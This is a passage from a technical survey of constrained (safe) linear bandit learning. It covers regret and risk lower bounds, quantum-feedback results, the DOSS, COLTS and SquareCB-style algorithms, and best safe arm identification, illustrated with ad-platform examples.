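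A one-dimensional example is enough for the proof. The learner chooses x between 0 and 1, earns x on average, and must satisfy ax ≤ 1/2, where a is either 1 or 1 + ε, with ε ≤ 1. The best actions are 1/2 and 1/(2(1 + ε)) respectively, which differ by about ε/2. The other two corners are much worse, since x = 0 earns nothing and x = 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/2.

Let m be the midpoint between the two best actions.

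1. If a = 1, any x below m loses at least ε/8 of reward. If a = 1 + ε, any x of m or more exceeds the limit by at least ε/4.
2. Rewards reveal nothing about a, and the mean safety readings in the two cases differ by at most ε. With unit Gaussian noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data separate two hypotheses, is at most ε²/2 per round. Over T rounds it is at most Tε²/2, or 1/2 if ε = 1/√T.
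3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most √((1/2)/2) = 1/2 between the two cases. Take the event that the learner plays m or higher in at least half of the rounds. Either this event has probability at least 1/4 when a = 1 + ε, or it fails with probability at least 1/4 when a = 1.
4. So in one of the two cases, the expected risk or the expected regret (counting only positive losses) is at least

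(1/4) · (T/2) · (ε/8) = √T/64.

This is only about 16 for a million rounds, so the result matters for its growth rate rather than its size. Gangrade and colleagues use a slightly different pair of problems and get the same constant.

The learner can choose whether to take the larger loss in regret or in risk. Under hard enforcement the risk is zero, so the regret has to be of order √T. On problems with a fixed gap, DOSS, an algorithm from the same paper that is optimistic about both vectors, instead has regret of order log²T and risk of Õ(√T).

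The √T loss also depends on counting tiny violations. If only violations larger than some tolerance count, DOSS's risk grows like log²T divided by the tolerance. Squaring each excess before summing has a similar effect, because an excess of 1/√T then adds only 1/T. A platform that regards 0.41 complaints per thousand slots as no worse than 0.40 can avoid this loss. A platform that chooses from a finite list of actions with clear gaps can avoid it too, because it can play an action on the list without knowing *a* exactly. In that case, regret and risk both grow like log²T.

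### The cost of a small starting margin

Hard enforcement requires a starting action with some safety margin, and *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* proves that a small margin makes learning more expensive. The theorem concerns a learner that chooses at random among K ≥ 4 separate actions, with a limit b on the expected cost of its choice and unit Gaussian noise. The learner knows one safe action, which has cost c₀ < b. Let

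B = max(√((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6(b − c₀)²)).

If T is at least K − 1 and at least 24eB (about 65B), then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least B.

The √T term is the ordinary cost of learning rewards when all safety costs are zero. The margin term comes from having to test an action to find out whether it is safe. The printed proof has errors, such as overlooking the best mixture in one of its two problems, so the constant 1/6 is doubtful. The idea still works with other numbers. Write c for the margin b − c₀ and consider three types of ad:

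| Type of ad | Mean reward | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| First, known to be safe | 0 | b − c |
| Second | 1 | b + c |
| Third | 3/4 | either b + c or b − c |

If the third type costs b + c, the best plan is to toss a coin between the first two, which earns 1/2, and every use of the third type loses 1/4. If it costs b − c, a coin toss between the second and third types earns 7/8, and a learner that ignores the third type loses at least 3/8 per round. The two possible costs differ by 2c, so the learner needs on the order of 1/c² tests to tell them apart. If the true cost is b + c, those tests lose reward in proportion to 1/c².

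With a margin of 0.02, the printed formula gives a loss of 417, which does not grow with T. When K = 4, the √T term exceeds this loss only after about 42 million rounds.

**A small margin also multiplies the √T loss.** If we lower the limit in the one-dimensional example from 1/2 to b, the empty action has a margin of b. The best action is 1/2 when a is 2b, and b/(2b + ε) when a is 2b + ε. These actions differ by about ε/(4b), so the same uncertainty about a causes a larger loss of reward when b is small.

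Suppose the learner must respect the limit in every round with probability at least 3/4. If a = 2b + ε, it may therefore go above b/(2b + ε) with probability at most 1/4. Until it does, the mean readings in the two cases differ by at most ε/2. With ε = 1/√T, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in probabilities to 1/4. So if a = 2b, the learner stays at or below b/(2b + ε) for the whole run with probability at least 1/2. Its regret is then at least

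√T/(6b)

once T ≥ 1/b². For b = 0.02 and a million rounds this is about 8,300, or 20 times the 417 from the published formula.

The same reasoning works in d dimensions if we put the unknown signs into the constraint. Let the reward be x₀, between 0 and 1, and let the safety cost be

2bx₀ + (1/(16√T)) Σ v_i z_i.

Setting each z_i to −v_i lowers the constraint value, which allows a larger x₀. A learner that cannot identify the signs loses slack of order d/√T in each round, and each unit of slack would add 1/(2b) to the reward. For small δ and T well above (d/b)², regret under hard enforcement is therefore of order d√T/b. Scaling the vectors to length at most 1 changes only the constants.

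### Comparison with the upper bounds

When the bounds on θ and a are fixed, ROFUL's upper bound is Õ(d√T/b). Its powers of T, d and b are therefore optimal in the worst case, and only constants and logarithms can be improved. Other methods still have gaps between their upper bounds and the lower bound. The table omits logarithms, and where it lists two lower bounds, the larger one applies.

| Method | Upper bound | Lower bound | Gap |
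|---|---|---|---|
| ROFUL | d√T/b | d√T/b | none |
| Safe-LTS | d^(3/2)√T/b | d√T/b | √d |
| Safe-PE, few directions | √(dT)/b² | √(dT), √T/b | at least 1/b |
| K separate actions, limit on expected cost | √(KT)/(b − c₀) | √(KT), √T/(b − c₀) | at most √K |

The last row uses the one-dimensional argument for a random choice between two actions, with b − c₀ in place of b.

For Safe-PE, either a better algorithm or a harder example could close the gap in b.

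In these worst cases, the best safe action also earns much more than the starting action. The difference in reward, Δ_r, is 1/2 in the one-dimensional example, where the loss is of order √T · Δ_r/(b − c₀). A company whose current policy is almost as good as x* could therefore lose much less. S-COLTS, the method of Gangrade and Saligrama, takes advantage of a small Δ_r. Zhang and colleagues list the leading term of its regret as Õ((1 + Δ_r/(b − c₀))d^(3/2)√T).

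The best achievable dependence on the gap between corners is also nearly known. Gangrade and colleagues define a gap Γ that measures how clearly the wrong sets of binding constraints differ from the right one. They prove that any method that always keeps both regret and risk below some power of T smaller than 1 must have regret or risk of at least order log T/Γ on some problem with a gap of at least Γ. For fixed d, DOSS's regret of order log²T/Γ is within a factor of log T of this lower bound.

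### What changes with quantum feedback

All these lower bounds assume that the learner gets one measured reading per round. The average of n such readings has an error of about 1/√n, which is why √T appears in the bounds. Zhang and colleagues instead use a reversible quantum circuit to generate the reward and the safety cost, though their learner still picks one ordinary action at a time. Rather than measure a random outcome after each run of the circuit, the learner can keep the possible outcomes in superposition, a quantum state that combines them, run the circuit forwards and backwards, and measure at the end.

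Quantum mean estimation then reaches an error of 1/n with about n runs, while ordinary averaging needs about n². In the one-dimensional example, t runs can locate a to within about 1/t, so the loss in round t can shrink like 1/t. These losses add up to about log T. Every run, including the backward ones, counts as a round and has to use a safe action.

Their algorithm, QRS-COLTS, respects all m limits in every round with high probability and has regret

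Õ(√(m + 1) · d²(1 + Δ_r/(b − c₀)) log^(3/2)T),

where b − c₀ is the starting action's smallest margin over the m limits. The algorithm repeats a single action throughout each stage. If w is its uncertainty about that action, the loss per round is at most proportional to w, and the stage lasts about 1/w rounds. The length of the stage therefore cancels out of its total loss. Each completed stage multiplies the determinant of the learner's data matrix by at least a constant, so there can be only about d log T stages. With ordinary averaging, a stage would need about 1/w² rounds, and the total would return to order √T.

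For a million rounds, log^(3/2)T is about 51 and √T is 1,000. But the quantum bound has a higher power of d and omits other logarithms and constants, so we can't tell from these numbers when the quantum method would start to perform better. If the learner measures every reading immediately, a quantum computer gives no such advantage, and the (d − 1)√T lower bound still applies.

A small margin increases regret even with quantum feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret must reach order Δ_r · min(T, 1/(b − c₀)) on some problem, even if the learner knows the margin exactly. They compare a problem where every action is safe with one where the more rewarding half of the actions is unsafe. One run of the circuit can change the learner's quantum state by only about three times the margin, so telling the problems apart takes a number of runs proportional to 1/(b − c₀). They leave open whether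 the regret due to a small margin has to be multiplied by the factors in d and log T, as it is in their upper bound. They report that GPT-6 Astra Pro, an AI model, proposed the lower bounds and that they verified the proofs themselves.

In another of their models, the learner can try several actions in superposition. A flag is measured after each query, and the run ends if the flag detects an unsafe action. If the total probability of triggering the flag must not exceed q, regret is Õ(d² log^(3/2)T + d⁴ log²T/q). This regret averages over the actions in each superposition, so the bound is not directly comparable with the others.

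The faster rates require feedback from a process that the learner can run in reverse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of using a quantum computer to simulate how to read out a superconducting qubit without pushing it into a higher energy level. An ad platform cannot reverse its customers' clicks and complaints, so the √T limit still applies.

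## Learning without a known safe action, and with less computation

Hard enforcement needs a starting action with some safety margin, and some problems have no obvious one. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a drug that patients may take only with enough of a second drug to control its side effects. The constraint is then a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the doses of the first and second drugs. Giving neither drug meets this constraint with equality, so it leaves no safety margin for testing other doses.

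A learner under soft enforcement can start without a known safe action. It plays actions that might be safe and drops them once it has enough data to conclude that they are not, accepting some risk (the total excess over the limit) in the process.

### Playing the possibly-safe action at full scale

Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm, DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection), plays whichever action in the possibly-safe set has the highest optimistic reward. ROFUL computes the same action but scales it down before playing it. In the first round of the two-ad example, a platform using DOSS may therefore fill every slot with the first type of ad, at twice the limit.

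Full-scale actions also give more information. For the platform that was stuck at (1/2, 0) with no data on the second type of ad, ROFUL tries (0, 0.4), while DOSS tries (0, 1). One full-scale trial gives as much information as about six at 40% scale.

The proof is shorter than for hard enforcement. As with ROFUL, the optimistic reward of x_t is at least θᵀx* whenever the confidence sets contain θ and a. Some vector in the confidence set for a also puts the cost of x_t at or below b. Both of these favourable values lie within

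r_t = 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}

of the truth. In any round, the learner therefore loses at most r_t of reward and exceeds the limit by at most r_t. It can make a big mistake only with an action it is very uncertain about, and then the mistake teaches it a lot about the reward or the constraint. Adding up the r_t as before shows that regret and risk are each at most

2β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

which is Õ(d√T). There is no factor of 1/b, which hard enforcement cannot avoid in the worst case.

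With the values used for ROFUL (λ = 1, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and S = 1.2), this bound is about 26,000 over a million rounds, compared with 137,000 for ROFUL's regret. However, the risk may also reach 26,000, an average of 0.026 per round, or 6.5% of the platform's limit of 0.4. The bound allows more risk per round early on, averaging 0.2 over the first 10,000 rounds.

### Counting the active constraints

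If the action set is a polytope (a region with flat sides), DOSS's regret on a fixed problem grows only like log²T, but its risk still grows like √T.

The usual proof of logarithmic regret relies on a fixed list of corners. Here the corners move whenever the estimate of *a* changes, so Gangrade and colleagues count constraints instead. In *d* dimensions, a corner is a point where *d* independent constraints are active, meaning they hold with equality. Although the learner never knows exactly where the best corner is, it can learn which constraints are active there.

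The two-ad example has four constraints: the unknown complaint limit and the known rules x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. These form six pairs. The last column lists how large r_t must be before DOSS can choose each wrong pair.

| Active constraints | Where they meet | What is wrong | Smallest r_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| complaint limit, slots full | (1/3, 2/3) | nothing, this is x* | none |
| complaint limit, none of the second type | (1/2, 0) | earns 1/2 | 0.074 |
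| slots full, none of the first type | (0, 1) | earns 1/2 | 0.167 |
| complaint limit, none of the first type | (0, 2) | needs twice the slots | 0.2 |
| slots full, none of the second type | (1, 0) | costs 0.8 | 0.4 |
| no ads of either type | (0, 0) | earns nothing | 0.667 |

The figure 0.074 comes from the case where the platform shows only the first type and believes that it is exactly at the complaint limit. Its true complaint rate is then at most 0.4 + r_t, so it fills at most 0.5 + 1.25r_t of the slots, and its reward is at most the same amount. But the true reward of DOSS's choice is never below 2/3 − r_t. These two bounds on the reward are consistent only if 0.5 + 1.25r_t ≥ 2/3 − r_t, which means r_t ≥ 0.074.

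The smallest number in the column is the gap Γ of the problem. Each round with a wrong pair adds at least Γ² to the sum of the r_t², and that sum is of order d²log²T. The number of such rounds is therefore of order d²log²T/Γ², and the regret from them is of order d²log²T/Γ.

In the remaining rounds the platform has the right pair. It fills all its slots and shows as much of the first type as its most favourable estimate of a allows. Since x* is possibly safe, that share is at least 1/3, so the platform earns at least 2/3 and has no regret. However, it exceeds the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√t and adds up to order √T. Gangrade and colleagues prove the general version under a mild condition, which mainly rules out redundant constraints that meet at x*.

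| Rounds T | Regret bound, any convex action set | Regret bound from active constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 26,000 | 9,100 |
| 100,000,000 | 314,000 | 13,300 |

The bound still allows about 123,000 rounds with a wrong pair in the first million, but the count was far lower in simulation. Gangrade and colleagues ran a relaxed version of DOSS 30 times, for 10,000 rounds each, on the two-dimensional problem of maximising x₁ + 2x₂ under an unknown limit x₂ ≤ 1/2. Most runs had at most 100 rounds with the wrong constraints. Average regret was close to zero, though a few runs reached about 100.

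DOSS had a risk of about 800, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. The risk from violations larger than 0.05 almost stopped growing after 5,000 rounds. Safe-LTS, which chooses only actions in the known-safe set, had regret of about 3,000 on the same problem. Gangrade and colleagues conclude that DOSS approaches the boundary faster from outside than Safe-LTS does from inside. That seems right, but comparing 3,000 with 800 overstates the difference, because falling short of the boundary by one unit of x₂ adds two units of regret, while overshooting it by one unit adds only one unit of risk.

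### What the learner has to compute

In every round, DOSS must find the best pair of an action x and a reward vector θ̃. It is easy to find the best action for a fixed θ̃, or the best θ̃ for a fixed action. But choosing both together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

When θ̃ is chosen optimally for each action x, the optimistic reward is convex in x, so climbing from one point can end at a corner that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Checking every corner of a cube in 56 dimensions would mean checking about 72 quadrillion points. Methods that use a larger bonus inside the known-safe set have the same difficulty.

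DOSS and ROFUL also have to search the possibly-safe set, which need not be convex. An action belongs to this set if at least one vector in the confidence set makes it safe, so the set is a union of many polytopes, one for each choice of constraint vectors.

The learner can make the search finite by replacing each ellipsoid with a polytope that contains it and has 2d corners. The best θ̃ and the most favourable constraint vector for each limit are then at corners of their polytopes. With m unknown limits, the learner solves one linear programme for each combination of corners, (2d)^(m+1) in all. The furthest corners are √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the ellipsoid, which raises the regret and risk bounds to Õ(d^(3/2)√T).

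For the ad example, this means solving 16 small programmes per round, which is easy. A recommender with 56 features and one limit requires 12,544 per round, and a problem with nine features and nine limits requires about 3.6 trillion.

Hard enforcement avoids this explosion because the known-safe set is convex. But that set has a curved boundary, so maximising a linear reward over it is a second-order cone programme rather than a linear programme. Solvers handle such programmes reliably but more slowly, and Gangrade and Saligrama write that a tenfold slowdown is not uncommon. This is partly because a learner with low regret tests a few directions far more than the others, which makes V_t ill-conditioned.

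An optimistic method with the relaxed reward set solves 2d of these cone programmes per round. Safe-LTS solves only one, because it replaces the search over θ̃ with a single random draw.

### One random vector for the reward and the constraints

Gangrade and Saligrama's COLTS (constrained linear Thompson sampling) extends random sampling to the constraint. The learner draws one plausible constraint vector ã instead of allowing for all of them, so the constraint becomes the linear inequality ãᵀx ≤ b. If the action set is a polytope, the whole problem is then an ordinary linear programme.

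In each round, the learner draws one random vector ζ and sets

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ

ã_t = â_t − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ.

With several limits, it subtracts the same noise from the estimate of every constraint vector. It then maximises θ̃_tᵀx subject to ã_tᵀx ≤ b.

The opposite signs ensure that a draw in favour of x* helps it in both respects. Let w = ‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹} and let u = V_t^(−1/2)x*/w, which is a unit vector. If the confidence sets hold, then

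θ̃_tᵀx* ≥ θᵀx* + β_t w(uᵀζ − 1)

ã_tᵀx* ≤ aᵀx* − β_t w(uᵀζ − 1).

Whenever uᵀζ ≥ 1, x* satisfies every limit in the sampled problem and has at least its true reward there. Gangrade and Saligrama draw ζ uniformly from a sphere of radius √(3d), so the condition holds with probability at least 0.28 in any dimension. In the ad example, where d = 2, the probability is about 0.37.

If the learner instead drew separate noise for the reward and each of nine limits, and all ten draws had to be favourable, the probability could fall to 0.28¹⁰, about three in a million.

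The table shows two opposite draws in the ad example, again with β_t = 1 and exact estimates. The last column is for S-COLTS, discussed later, which scales an action down if it fails the usual safety test.

| Data | Draw ζ | Solver's action | Reward | True safety cost | Reward after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_t = 100·I | (1.10, 2.19) | (0.591, 0.409) | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.508 |
| V_t = 100·I | (−1.10, −2.19) | (0.440, 0) | 0.440 | 0.352 | 0.440 |
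| V_t = 10,000·I | (1.10, 2.19) | (0.363, 0.637) | 0.682 | 0.418 | 0.641 |
| V_t = 10,000·I | (−1.10, −2.19) | (0.302, 0.698) | 0.651 | 0.381 | 0.651 |

When the platform has little data, a favourable draw makes it overshoot badly and an unfavourable one makes x* look unsafe. As it collects more data, both kinds of draw lead to actions near x*.

A sampled problem can also have no solution, or an unsafe one. Gangrade and Saligrama deal with this in three ways, depending on what the learner knows.

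### With a known safe action: S-COLTS

S-COLTS enforces the limit in every round. It starts by repeating the known safe action x₀ until it has estimated the margin b − c₀ to within a factor of two, where c₀ = aᵀx₀. After that it repeats x₀ only when its uncertainty about x₀ is too large compared with the margin. In every other round it

1. draws ζ and solves the sampled linear programme;
2. moves the solution towards x₀ until it passes the safety test for the whole confidence set;
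3. plays the result and records the reward and safety cost.

The curved constraint now appears only in step 2, which is an easy search along a line. The safety guarantee comes entirely from this step, so it does not depend on how the learner draws ζ.

To bound the regret, call a choice useful if the reward it loses is no greater than the learner's uncertainty about it. When uᵀζ ≥ 1, the solver's choice is useful. Any action that loses more than its uncertainty has a sampled reward below θᵀx*, and the solver could have picked x* instead. Useful choices therefore turn up in at least a constant fraction of rounds, on average. The proof compares every other round with the most recent useful choice. That older action may fail the new sampled constraint, so the proof scales it towards x₀, which brings in the factor

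1 + Δ_r/(b − c₀),

where Δ_r is the reward that x₀ loses compared with x*. Regret is this factor times Õ(d^(3/2)√T), plus a term of order d²Δ_r/(b − c₀)² that grows only logarithmically with T.

| Starting action x₀ | Δ_r | Margin b − c₀ | 1 + Δ_r/(b − c₀) | Δ_r/(b − c₀)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.4 | 2.67 | 4.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.167 | 0.2 | 1.83 | 4.2 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.017 | 0.02 | 1.83 | 42 |

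A starting action close to both the limit and the best reward no longer increases the main term. LC-LUCB, which must allow for gains that may not exist, had a multiplier of 36 for the last row. The small margin still makes the platform spend longer on x₀.

The proof's constants are very large, however. For the ad example, starting from the empty action, they give a regret bound of roughly 35 million over a million rounds, although no policy's regret can exceed 667,000. The theorem shows how regret grows, but its bound is too loose to indicate how large the regret will be.

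### Without one: E-COLTS and R-COLTS

E-COLTS drops the scaling step and plays the solver's action directly. It does not need to know a safe action, but it assumes that one with a positive margin exists (Slater's condition). It regularly plays through a fixed list of well-separated actions, and also does so whenever the solver finds no solution, so that the sampled problems eventually have solutions.

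Its risk is Õ(d^(3/2)√T). Its regret has the same factor as S-COLTS, but with the best comparison action in place of x₀. The learner never finds out which action that is. In the ad example, the smallest possible factor is 1 + 5/6 ≈ 1.83, where 5/6 is the rate at which the best reward rises with the limit.

The theorem also has a term that grows like one over the fourth power of the comparison action's margin. This term has a factor of d in Gangrade and Saligrama's summary table, but d³ in the theorem.

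The forced exploration can take many rounds. With the β_t used here, E-COLTS explores in about 8,700 of the first million rounds in the ad example, and the same rule requires more than 400,000 with 56 features. Gangrade and Saligrama expect that in practice a learner can skip most of the forced exploration and explore only when the sampled problem has no solution, but they have no proof.

R-COLTS only needs a safe action to exist, even if that action is exactly on the limit. In each round it draws several vectors ζ, solves a linear programme for each and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward. Each draw has a probability of at least 0.28 of favouring x*, so with enough draws at least one almost certainly does. The highest sampled reward is then at least θᵀx*, and the rest of the proof is the same as for DOSS. The number of draws per round grows like log t and is only about 125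 in round one million.

Under hard enforcement, the platform was stuck because its only known safe action, showing just the second type of ad, was exactly at the limit. R-COLTS allows some excess complaints, so it can test the first type and learn whether it is safe.

R-COLTS also has much better constants than S-COLTS. In the ad example over a million rounds, its proof bounds regret and risk each by about 45,000, less than twice the bound for DOSS. This ratio grows with dimension and is about 7 for 56 features.

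The next table compares the methods for m unknown limits and omits logarithms from the bounds. F is 1 + Δ_r/(b − c₀). The linear programmes apply when the action set is a polytope.

| Method | What it assumes | Regret | Risk | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bonus, ROFUL | known safe action | d√T/(b − c₀) | 0 | NP-hard |
| Larger bonus, relaxed | known safe action | d^(3/2)√T/(b − c₀) | 0 | 2d cone programmes |
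| Safe-LTS | known safe action | d^(3/2)√T/(b − c₀) | 0 | 1 cone programme |
| S-COLTS | known safe action | F·d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 1 linear programme |
| DOSS | a safe action exists | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| DOSS, relaxed | a safe action exists | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | (2d)^(m+1) linear programmes |
| E-COLTS | an action with positive margin exists | smallest F·d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | at most 1 linear programme |
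| R-COLTS | a safe action exists | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | about log t linear programmes |

Every fast method in the table has an extra √d factor in its bound. Gangrade and Saligrama note that all known fast methods for ordinary linear bandits also have this factor, so the unknown constraint is not the cause.

R-COLTS also adapts most easily to a recommender that serves a different user in each round. S-COLTS would need one action that is safe for every user by a known margin, which Gangrade and Saligrama consider unrealistic.

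### How COLTS performed

Gangrade and Saligrama tested their methods on a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown limits, each with a threshold of 0.27. They ran each method 100 times for 50,000 rounds.

The experiment without a known safe action used the simplest version of the method, with one draw per round and no forced exploration. Its median regret was about 600, far below the 6,600 that d√(T log T) would give. Its risk was about 3,300, or roughly 0.07 per round, which is about a quarter of the threshold and a lot for a safety limit. Drawing one or two extra samples per round lowered regret considerably and raised risk slightly.

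With a known safe action, they compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS:

| | S-COLTS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 100 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Median regret | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Total computing time | 18.7 minutes | 96.7 minutes |
| Time per round | 0.22 milliseconds | 1.16 milliseconds |

The speed-up is about fivefold. The millisecond saved might matter to a platform that makes a choice for every visitor, but not to one that chooses its mix of ads once an hour.

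These results don't test the regret theorems very directly. The experiments drew ζ from a sphere of radius 0.5 instead of 5.2, because pilot runs showed that small noise was enough. But if ζ has length 0.5, the condition uᵀζ ≥ 1 can never hold, so the proof gives no regret bound for this version, though S-COLTS keeps its safety guarantee. The test problem also has an empty action that always satisfies the sampled limits, so the solver always finds a solution and E-COLTS never needs its forced exploration. The experiments don't include DOSS because it would have been far too slow.

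The experiments support using the same noise for the reward and every limit. Using separate noise for each gave about three times the regret, with risk lower by a factor of about 1.5. In a two-dimensional test with up to 1,000 limits, separate noise made draws that favoured x* exponentially rarer as the number of limits grew, while shared noise kept their frequency stable. Separate noise still worked better than this rarity suggests, because the solver often found another action with a high enough sampled reward, though no proof explains this yet.

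### A penalty that adjusts to the estimates

When the learner has finitely many actions, it can avoid both confidence sets and optimisation over a continuous region. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) adapts SquareCB, an earlier bandit algorithm that needs only a regression method to predict the result of each action. The responses can be nonlinear, as long as the true response belongs to the family of functions that the regression method can learn.

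The learner gives each action a score, which is its estimated reward minus μ times its estimated safety cost. It plays every action other than the leader with probability

1/(K + γ·gap),

where the gap is the difference between that action's score and the highest score, and γ controls how much the learner explores. The leader gets the remaining probability. In each round, the learner picks the smallest μ for which the expected estimated cost is at most b, up to a fixed maximum. If the cost jumps from above b to below it at some μ, the learner mixes the distributions on either side.

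Unlike a fixed penalty, this weight changes with the estimates. Suppose the platform must give all its slots to one type of ad, its estimates are exact and γ = 100. It sets μ to 0.85, which puts the first type's score 0.01 below the second type's. The platform then shows the first type with probability 1/(2 + 100 × 0.01) = 1/3, which is the best safe choice.

Other penalty methods raise μ after rounds above the limit and lower it after rounds below, so a few cautious rounds can offset later violations. Pandit and colleagues calculate μ afresh from the current estimates, and their violation bound counts only the amounts above the limit. If Q is the regression method's total squared prediction error, which must grow slowly, the violation is of order √(KTQ) regardless of the largest available margin, and the regret is of order √(KTQ) divided by that margin.

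This is soft enforcement of a limit on the expected cost of a random choice. In the basic version, the expectation also averages over users. A second version applies the limit to each user separately and works for any sequence of users, provided each has a safe option with a positive margin.

For linear responses, Q is about d log T, so the bounds are of order √(KdT), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the margin. With d = 56 features and K = 100 actions, √(Kd) is about 75, compared with d^(3/2) ≈ 419 for R-COLTS. If the ad shares can vary continuously, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

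The method does not require a known safe action, but it does require knowing the size of the available margin, which determines the maximum for μ. In one test, the method chose among eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building, with a limit of 10 kelvin-hours of discomfort per day. When Pandit and colleagues set this maximum to 0.1, below the 0.31 that the problem required, discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run.

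With the proper maximum, constrained SquareCB's violations in the building and in a simulated drone were six to nine times lower than those of two other penalty methods. Its regret on the drone was 57, against 94 and 88 for the others. Much of the difference came from the start of the run. The other methods begin with no penalty, and on the drone they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while constrained SquareCB took fewer than 1,000.

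## Finding the best safe action instead of earning while learning

So far, every round has counted towards a learner's regret or risk, including those spent learning. But an advertiser may run a short test, pick one ad from a list and show it for the rest of a year-long campaign. It then mainly cares whether that ad is the best one that keeps complaints within the limit.

In constrained best-arm identification, the learner tests actions, also called arms, from a finite list to find the best safe one. In the fixed-confidence version, it must name that action with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few tests as possible. In the fixed-budget version, it has T tests and tries to minimise the probability of a wrong answer. Each test counts the same whatever the action earns, so the learner can test a low-reward action, such as a poor ad, if doing so is informative.

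### Which tests have to be safe

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) and *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) require every test to respect the limit with high probability. Three other papers apply the limit only to the final answer: *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022), *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022), and *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025).

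| Work | What the learner doesn't know | Must tests be safe? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | effect and toxicity of each drug | yes | fixed confidence |
| Shang and colleagues | θ and a | yes | fixed confidence |
| Lindner and colleagues | a | no | fixed confidence |
| Camilleri and colleagues | θ and a | no | fixed confidence |
| Bian and Tan | θ and a | no | fixed budget |

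Unsafe tests are acceptable if they harm nobody. For example, Lindner and colleagues describe a car maker that tests driving software in a simulator and asks people how safe the driving feels.

### Two ways to rule out an action

Suppose the two-ad example now has a third type of ad, and the platform must give all its slots to one type. The limit is still 0.4.

| Type of ad | Mean reward | Mean safety cost |
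|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.41 |

The second type is the best safe action. To be sure of this, the platform has to show that the second type is safe and rule out the other two. It can rule out the first type only by showing that it is unsafe, because that type earns more than the second. It can rule out the third type by showing either that it is unsafe or that it earns less than the second.

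With ρ = 0.1, about 0.11/e² tests of each type are enough to estimate all three rewards and all three safety costs to within e, with 95% probability. Proving whether an action is safe requires e to be at most half the distance between its safety cost and the limit, and comparing two rewards requires e to be at most a quarter of their difference.

| What the platform shows | Size of the gap | Tests |
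|---|---|---|
| First type is unsafe | 0.4 | 3 |
| Second type is safe | 0.2 | 11 |
| Third type is unsafe | 0.01 | 4,385 |
| Third type earns less than the second | 0.4 | 11 of each |

The platform can use the same 11 tests of the second type for both claims about it, so 25 tests are enough. A platform that first sorted every ad into safe and unsafe would need about 4,400, nearly all of them to settle a question about an ad that it would never choose. (These counts assume that the person planning the test knows the gaps. A learner that has to discover them needs somewhat more.)

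The platform can rule out an action as inferior only once it has shown that a better one is safe. If the second type had a cost of 0.399, proving it safe would take about 438,000 tests, and until then the third type might still be the best safe choice.

Evidence about reward and safety may also come from separate tests. For example, a survey can measure annoyance without measuring clicks. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) studies this case and gives a method that asymptotically matches the lower bound on the number of tests.

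### Spreading the tests when responses are linear

If actions share features, a test of one ad also gives information about others, so the learner has to decide how to divide its tests. Let p(x) be the fraction of tests it spends on action x, and let V_p = Σ p(x)xxᵀ. For a learner that knows θ but not a, Lindner and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

H = min over p of the largest ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹}/(b − aᵀx)²,

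where x ranges over the actions that earn at least as much as x*. With unit Gaussian noise, their lower bound on the expected number of tests is 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) times this quantity. A problem is hard if a rewarding action is close to the limit and the available tests say little about it.

In the three-ad example each type has its own feature, and H = 1/0.4² + 1/0.2² = 31.25. The best plan uses 20% of its tests on the first type, 80% on the second and none on the third, because the platform already knows that the third earns less. The general worst-case bound is d/C², where C is the distance from the limit to the nearest action on the list. The bound is 30,000 here because it includes the third type, which is the nearest to the limit.

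Their algorithm, ACOL (adaptive constraint learning), keeps a list of actions not yet shown to be safe or unsafe whose reward is higher than that of the best action already proved safe. In each phase it allocates its tests to shrink the largest uncertainty on this list, and it stops when the list is empty. Like Safe-PE, it plans each phase in advance, which allows narrower confidence sets but requires discarding the data from earlier phases. In the worst case, the number of tests matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. On easier problems ACOL may need more tests than H implies, because the actions with lower reward than x* are not known at the start.

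The theory is still too conservative for practical use. In a driving simulator, ACOL needed about 100,000 tests. A greedy version with a hand-tuned confidence radius needed about 1,000. It still found the right answer whenever the radius was above a certain size, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

Lindner and colleagues also tried methods designed to keep regret low. They adapted the approach of Amani's and Moradipari's groups so that the learner always tested the most rewarding action it knew to be safe. This learner got stuck on most of their problems. On a problem built to avoid that, with ten actions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, θ = a = 1 and b = 0.25, it needed far more tests than the greedy version of ACOL. Safe tests give less information here, since one test of x = 1 reveals as much about a as roughly 20 tests of the best safe action, x = 2/9.

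### When the reward is also unknown

Camilleri and colleagues let the learner start without knowing either vector. Their algorithm, BESIDE (best safe arm identification), alternates between tests that locate actions relative to the limit and tests that compare rewards, and halves its tolerance each time. For a single limit, an action x adds roughly

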